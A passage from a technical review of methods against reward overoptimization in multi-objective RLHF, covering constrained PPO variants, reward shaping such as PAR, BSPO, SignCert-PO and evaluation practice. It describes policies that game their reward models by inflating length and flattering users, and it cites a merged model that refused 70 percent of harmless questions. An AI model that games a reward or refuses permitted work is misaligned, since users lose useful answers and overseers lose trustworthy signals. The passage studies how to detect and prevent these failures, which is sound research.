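Noise made the multipliers unstable in practice, so Moskovitz and colleagues bounded them with a sigmoid in μ-PPO, which keeps each weight between 0 and 1, and with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) in ξ-PPO, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Closeness to the reference policy gets a weight equal to the number of rewards minus the sum of their weights. They also used little momentum in the multiplier updates, because otherwise a weight could stay high long after its reward had reached the target.

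Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, re-implemented ξ-PPO for a 7-billion-parameter policy and a single learned reward model. They replaced the tanh function with clipping between −1 and 1 because their large batches left few training steps, and tanh kept the weight high for too long after the policy had met its target.

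The slope of tanh helps explain the delay. In the original algorithm, the multiplier's update is proportional to this slope, which is 1 at a weight of 0 but only about 0.08 at a weight of 0.96. A multiplier that has grown this large therefore falls at about 8 percent of its full speed.

Weights can also oscillate without settling. In an example run from the preprint by Moskovitz and colleagues, the weights on both rewards swung between positive and negative. The optimistic method of Li and colleagues addresses this problem, but it keeps multipliers at zero or above, so a developer would have to add an upper limit as a separate constraint to hold a reward at an exact target.

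### Results against ordinary PPO

Moskovitz and colleagues gave ordinary PPO ten tuning runs to choose its reward weights, as many as they had used to find the proxy points. They then trained each method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its target, which may explain the difference. All-PPO did worse than both, probably because its objective rewards increases in the same scores that its constraints hold down, which made training oscillate.

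Besides plotting these comparisons as curves, the paper gives quality scores for sample replies to three random prompts. Ordinary PPO scored 0.62, 0.64 and 0.64, μ-PPO scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.67, and ξ-PPO scored 0.65, 0.69 and 0.70. In one conversation, a doctor is about to examine a patient with a sore throat and a headache, and the model writes the patient's reply. The μ-PPO reply began "What's wrong with your food?" and scored 0.67, while the ordinary PPO reply told the doctor "You're always so busy" and scored 0.64. Neither reply is good, so a gain of a few hundredths on this measure does not show that people would notice an improvement.

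The experiment also used the same measure to set the targets and evaluate the policies, which favors the constrained methods. A stricter test would use a different measure for each.

The tests of the targets themselves are more convincing. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both targets by 10 percent, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but leveled off at a lower quality. When they raised both targets by 10 percent, the policy kept optimizing the rewards after they stopped being useful, and quality also fell. Targets from the fitted surface worked better than the two separate proxy points.

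They also trained ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO was more stable overall, but in one of its runs the METEOR score fell below the target and quality dropped after about twice the normal training time.

### Searching for targets in a single run

Ten preliminary runs would be expensive for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried adjusting the targets during training with Nelder-Mead, a search method that needs only measurements of quality and no gradients. For two rewards, it works as follows:

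1. Choose three pairs of targets close to the scores of the model before training.
2. Use ξ-PPO to bring the policy to each pair in turn, and measure its quality there.
3. Replace the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the midpoint between the other two.
4. Measure quality at the new pair. Depending on the result, try a pair further out or closer in, or move all the pairs toward the best one. Then repeat from step 3.

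Suppose the worst pair is (0.40, 0.16) for intent and METEOR, and the other two are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.42, 0.20). The midpoint of those two is (0.43, 0.19), so the search tries (0.46, 0.22) next. If the policy cannot reach a pair within an eighth of the total training steps, the algorithm measures quality at the values it has reached and moves on.

The search achieved strong results in one run of 256,000 steps. Ordinary PPO and ξ-PPO each needed about 1.4 million steps, counting their ten preliminary runs. With a third reward, the search outperformed ordinary PPO and used a third as many steps. BLEU, the third reward, measures word overlap and was already part of the quality measure, so this was a weaker test.

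Nelder-Mead can settle on a local peak, as it did in one run. It also measures quality only when the policy reaches a pair of targets or runs out of time, so it can miss a better policy along the way. Moskovitz and colleagues add that only a small range of targets was achievable in their task, so the first three pairs may already have included a reasonable one.

### When the targets are wrong or out of date

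Both ways of finding targets require a trustworthy measure of quality. To fit their surface, Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality 20 times in each of ten runs, for a total of 200 evaluations. The surface kept its basic shape with only five measurements per run, or 50 in total. Even 50 evaluations are a lot of work if people have to judge hundreds of responses each time, though they take little effort with automatic measures.

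A useful proxy point may not exist. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with five possible responses. If the reward overrates two rare, bad responses, stronger optimization raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. If the most overrated response is already the most common one, quality falls from the start. In that case, the best target is the reference policy's own score, and the reward is not worth training on.

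Targets can also go out of date. METEOR and the intent reward have fixed scales, but a learned reward model has an arbitrary zero. If a developer retrains it and all scores rise by 2, a policy that meets the old target will be 2 points short of the intended one. Harder training prompts can cause the opposite error, because the same quality may earn a lower average score, and the multiplier will then push the policy past the useful point. A developer therefore needs to measure the proxy points again after changing the reward model, the prompts or the starting policy.

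Even an up-to-date target controls only the average score, and different policies can have the same average. Dai, Chen and colleagues ran ordinary PPO several times and chose the most conservative proxy point they found, yet the true quality of their ξ-PPO policy kept changing while its reward stayed near the target.

### Rewards that level off

A developer can also limit a reward without measuring a proxy point, by making each response's reward level off at high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of doing this. The simplest is a hard cap, such as min(r, 5), which gives no extra reward for scores above 5. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

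σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy to the same prompt. This is the preference probability from the log-sigmoid reward, without the logarithm.

Suppose a good response scores 3 points above the reference and an exploit scores 6 above. PAR gives them rewards of 0.953 and 0.998. With β = 0.1, training on the original scores would multiply the odds of the exploit relative to the good response by about 10 trillion, while training on the PAR rewards would multiply them by only about 1.6. PAR still rewards the exploit more, and unlike a negative multiplier, it never pushes a score back down.

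Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, with PPO. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, adjusted for length, and the trained model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original reward | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
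| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Weight-averaged reward model | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its ceiling rises with the policy's average score. The log-sigmoid transformation, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had found helpful, did not prevent overoptimization in these experiments. Fu and colleagues centered it on the estimated 85th percentile of the reference responses' scores, so the reward leveled off later. Simply rescaling the reward to between 0 and 1 did almost as well as PAR, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from bounding the reward rather than from the shape of the curve.

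A policy that loses 99.9 percent of comparisons is also a weak baseline. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 or lowering the hard cap improved the win rate, so better tuning would probably have narrowed the gap.

PAR also makes it easier to decide when to stop training. In these experiments, the win rate was still high when the training reward stopped rising, so a developer could stop at that plateau without repeatedly measuring quality. A plateau does not prove that quality is high, because the reward can also level off when the model is exploiting it.

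The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's critic, a second network that GRPO lacks, which predicts future reward and becomes unreliable when rewards are very large. GRPO's normalization may also undo the leveling off, because after normalization a gap of 0.045 points between the good response and the exploit can count as much as a gap of 3.

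## Testing whether every objective survived

A policy can meet every target and limit set in training and still lose an objective, because the training scores come from the same reward models that the policy may have learned to exploit. A developer who wants to know what survived needs measurements from outside the training reward:

1. Choose an evaluator that shares neither preference data nor a base model with the reward models.
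2. Train at several strengths of the KL penalty and plot quality against KL divergence.
3. Report each objective separately, including the average of its worst 1 or 5 percent of responses.
4. Track length, format and refusal rate.
5. Have people read samples.

### Choosing the evaluator

Testing a model on new prompts is not an independent check if the reward model that supplied the training rewards also scores the answers. Yuan and colleagues scored answers to held-out prompts this way in one experiment. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 79.5 when trained with their adaptive weights and 78.9 with equal weights. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward model could have produced the same gain.

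A language model that never saw the preference data makes a better evaluator. Eisenstein and colleagues showed PaLM 2 each pair of responses in both orders, because judges can favor whichever comes first. They sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. A developer with several objectives should have the judge assess each one separately, since an overall verdict can favor a response that is more helpful but less safe. Such a judge can reveal errors specific to the reward models used in training, but not biases it shares with them.

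The evaluator should also not be used for tuning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used the gold model both to choose each method's settings and to grade the results. That is acceptable in a controlled comparison, but a developer who does this may choose settings that score well because of the evaluator's errors.

The reward model also needs to be retested on the policy's current outputs. Ono and colleagues found that its agreement with the gold model dropped toward 50 percent, the level expected by chance, as a policy trained without their safeguard moved away from its starting point. Comparing reward models with each other can also reveal a problem, and it requires no new labels. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank the same five responses at intervals during training, and the rankings diverged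 as training went on. But reward models that share an error can continue to agree.

### Varying the optimization

A developer should train policies with several KL coefficients and save checkpoints from each run, because a single checkpoint cannot show whether quality is still rising or has passed its peak. The average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses sampled from a checkpoint estimates its KL divergence from π₀.

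Plotting quality against training steps can make a method look safer only because its KL divergence grows more slowly. Suppose that after 1,000 steps one method has reached a divergence of 100 and its quality is falling, while another has reached 20 and its quality is rising. A plot of quality against KL divergence would show whether the second method is following the same curve more slowly.

If an objective's training score rises while its measured quality falls, the policy is probably overoptimizing that score. If the training score falls too, the policy is sacrificing the objective for others. The useful range of divergence changes with the reward model, the task and the length of the responses, so no single threshold applies to every model. In the experiments of Ono and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter policy peaked at a divergence of about 100.

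The curve from one run also does not show how much runs differ. Banerjee and colleagues measured this variation by training eighty policies with each method. If 30 percent of runs end worse than the reference policy, a developer who trains only three policies has a 34 percent chance of seeing no failure. Reporting every run is therefore more informative than reporting only the best one or the average.

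### Separate objectives and worst responses

An average over objectives can rise while one of them collapses, as happened when Yuan and colleagues trained on accuracy, format and length with equal weights. Reporting a separate average for each objective still doesn't show how many responses meet all of them. If 90 percent of responses are accurate and 90 percent are safe, the share that are both could be anywhere from 80 to 90 percent.

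Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by tracking the share of responses that passed on format and length but failed on accuracy. That share grew rapidly as accuracy fell. A developer can count such combinations for any pass-or-fail objectives to see which qualities the policy is trading off against each other, though only among the qualities measured.

To detect rare failures, an evaluator can sort the responses by their score on each objective in turn and average the worst 5 percent. In the earlier example with 95 responses at a cost of −1 and five at +10, the overall average was −0.45, but the worst 5 percent averaged +10.

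Checking the worst responses requires a large sample, because the worst 1 percent of 1,000 responses is only ten. If a developer checks 300 responses and finds no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, because a policy with that rate has a 5 percent chance of passing. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 responses. Checking only the lowest-scoring responses also misses any failure that the evaluator scores too highly.

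In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared whole distributions of scores instead of averages. They put the training and gold models' scores on a common scale, then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions. Repeated rounds of new preference data brought the two models' average scores closer together, but the distance between the distributions still grew at high KL divergence. The measure needs a gold model, and it may miss cases where the two distributions match but the models rank individual responses differently.

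### Plain statistics and human reading

Statistics such as response length can reveal an exploit that a learned evaluator scores highly. Dai, Chen and colleagues tracked response length under several training methods. With ordinary PPO and UWO, responses grew almost to the maximum length allowed. WCO made them shorter, and with constrained PPO their length changed unpredictably. A developer should therefore compare these statistics with the reference policy's and watch for changes in either direction.

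Evaluators should count refusals separately for harmless and harmful prompts. One of the merged models tested by Liang and colleagues had the highest learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness but refused 70 percent of harmless factual questions. Such counts detect known exploits with little effort, but they miss an invented citation in an answer of normal length. A change in length may also just mean that answers have improved.

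People who read the responses can notice failures that nobody thought to count. They should read a random sample, along with the responses that earned the highest training rewards, where exploits are most likely, and those on which the training reward and the outside evaluator disagree most. They should not know which policy wrote each response. Readers will still miss rare failures and errors that take expertise to detect. They can also favor flattery, as users did when they liked the faulty GPT-4o update in its trial.

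### The BSPO comparison

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested more of the methods in this reference under one setup than most other studies have. They used Alpaca-7B as the policy, an 8-billion-parameter gold model to relabel 30,000 preference pairs, and proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They compared PPO with and without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO with four reward models each, constrained PPO, and their own method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO).

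BSPO is designed to keep the policy's outputs similar to the reward model's training data. The reward model keeps its original output layer alongside the new one for scores, and uses the original layer to learn to predict the next token of responses in the preference data. BSPO treats a token as unsupported if the reward model gives it a probability below 0.0001.

BSPO applies its penalty through PPO's critic. Suppose the policy writes a bizarre word and the reward model scores the full response 6. In ordinary PPO, the critic learns to predict a high reward after that word. BSPO instead trains the critic to predict −15, below any possible reward, so the policy learns to avoid the word. Unlike WCO and UWO, BSPO leaves the scores of familiar responses unchanged.

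The detector identified responses that the proxy reward model scored unreliably. In three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 percent of comparisons involving only supported tokens, but on only 58 to 62 percent of those with unsupported tokens.

BSPO's gold score kept rising and finished highest with all three proxy sizes, while most of the other methods overoptimized. Constrained PPO's gold score kept changing. The paper shows these results as curves, but gives exact figures for a second experiment, in which GPT-4o compared policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows how often each policy beat the original Alpaca-7B.

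| Training | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |
| UWO | Not tested | Not tested |
| Constrained PPO | Not tested | Not tested |

BSPO also won 56.8 percent of direct comparisons with WCO after 158 steps. These results are encouraging, but researchers usually know how to tune their own method better than its rivals. The four reward models in each ensemble differed only in their random seed, which makes for the least diverse kind of ensemble. Every experiment used a single reward, so none shows whether BSPO protects a secondary objective.

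### Reruns by other groups

Ono and colleagues tested UWO, BSPO and AdvPO against their own method, SignCert-PO, which guards against errors that reverse the sign of a response's advantage. For each response, it calculates how much the reward model's output layer would have to change to flip that sign:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the response's embedding from the group's average

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/radius, where ε is the size of the error to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5 and their embeddings are 1 and 5 units from the average, so their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5, so training now discourages the second response.

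The next table gives each policy's win rate against human-written reference responses. A gold model judged the policies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones. Dr.GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
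|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

BSPO did best in one of the six settings but worse than plain Dr.GRPO in two others, and on instructions it scored below the starting policy. UWO trailed Dr.GRPO on every summarization test but beat it on both instruction tests. To keep the total size similar, UWO's three reward models were smaller than the single one used by the other methods, which may have hurt its results. Many of the UWO and BSPO figures come from a single run, while Dr.GRPO's results had a standard deviation of up to 6.5 points between runs. SignCert-PO came first in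 five of the six settings, but the comparison comes from the paper that proposed it.

Wolf and colleagues had no new training method to promote, although one of them, Robert Kirk, had also worked on the ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues. They ran four rounds of training on a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the latest policy's responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model. They compared several ways of using the reward models from all the rounds so far: taking the mean score, taking the lowest score, averaging the models' weights, and using only the newest model.

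With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models' scores or their weights worked about as well as using the newest model alone. Training one reward model on the preference data from every round worked better. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores and worst-case optimization (WCO) improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to the result from training one model on all the data. Developers who can collect new labels should therefore probably do so before building an ensemble. However, the models were tiny, and every approach still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

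Comparisons of multi-objective methods usually appear in papers that propose a new one. *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses a rewarded soup and a weighted sum as baselines. It trains the soup's experts with DPO and the weighted-sum policy with PPO, so any difference between the two baselines could come from the training algorithm. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximizes one objective while keeping the others above set minimums. It reports higher rewards than its baselines for 1.3-billion-parameter models, but higher rewards alone do not rule out overoptimization.

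### What each method's evidence measured

In the table below, "none" means that no study discussed here made the measurement. The second column includes larger reward models used as evaluators.

| Method | Gold model | Human judgment | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles: mean, WCO, UWO | Coste and colleagues; Dai, Chen and colleagues; Ono and colleagues; Wolf and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | PaLM 2 and GPT-4o as judges |
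| Weight-averaged reward models | Fu and Xue; Wolf and colleagues | None | DeepSeek-V3 as judge |
| AdvPO | Ono and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4 as judge |
| BSPO | Dai, Chen and colleagues; Ono and colleagues | None | GPT-4o as judge |
| Weighted sum | Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | None | Known answers in math; training rewards |
| Log-sigmoid sum | Wang, Nagpal and colleagues | None | PaLM 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as judges |
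| Worst objective | None | None | GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges |
| Priority order | None | None | Known answers in math |
| Rewarded soup | None | Liang and colleagues | Mostly training rewards |
| Limit on harm | None | Dai, Pan and colleagues; Pandit and colleagues | GPT-4 as judge; training cost models |
| Reward targets | Dai, Chen and colleagues | None | Word overlap and diversity |

The human judgments compare finished policies, so they do not show how quality changed as optimization increased. Most of the gold-model experiments used only one objective, but Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tracked helpfulness and harmlessness together.

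### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of these experiments used policies of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and their results show no consistent trend as models grow. SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO on summaries shrank from 39 points with Pythia 1B to 8 with Pythia 2.8B, which suggests that safeguards matter less when the reward model is better, although the evaluator also changed between those two sizes. Wolf and colleagues found that ensembles gained more than other approaches from larger reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models of every size up to 3 billion parameters overrated the responses they selected. A larger policy may also learn exploits that a smaller one could not carry out.

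In long agentic tasks, a model takes many actions before it receives a reward, and small risks add up. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, a task with 200 actions has an 18 percent chance of including at least one harmful action. An evaluator that reads only the final answer could miss that action, so the test has to cover the full record of actions.

Methods designed for short responses may also behave differently on long tasks. Suppose 0.1 percent of a policy's tokens are unsupported under BSPO. About 61 percent of 500-token responses would contain no unsupported tokens, but only about one in 22,000 records of 10,000 tokens would contain none. Almost every long task would incur the penalty, even if nothing had gone wrong.

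Direct evidence at larger scale is scarce. The LMOPD experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model but tested it on individual math problems. The GPT-4o update shows that a combined reward can damage a deployed model, but OpenAI published no comparison of aggregation rules. No study discussed here tested these rules against a gold model or human judgment in long agentic training.
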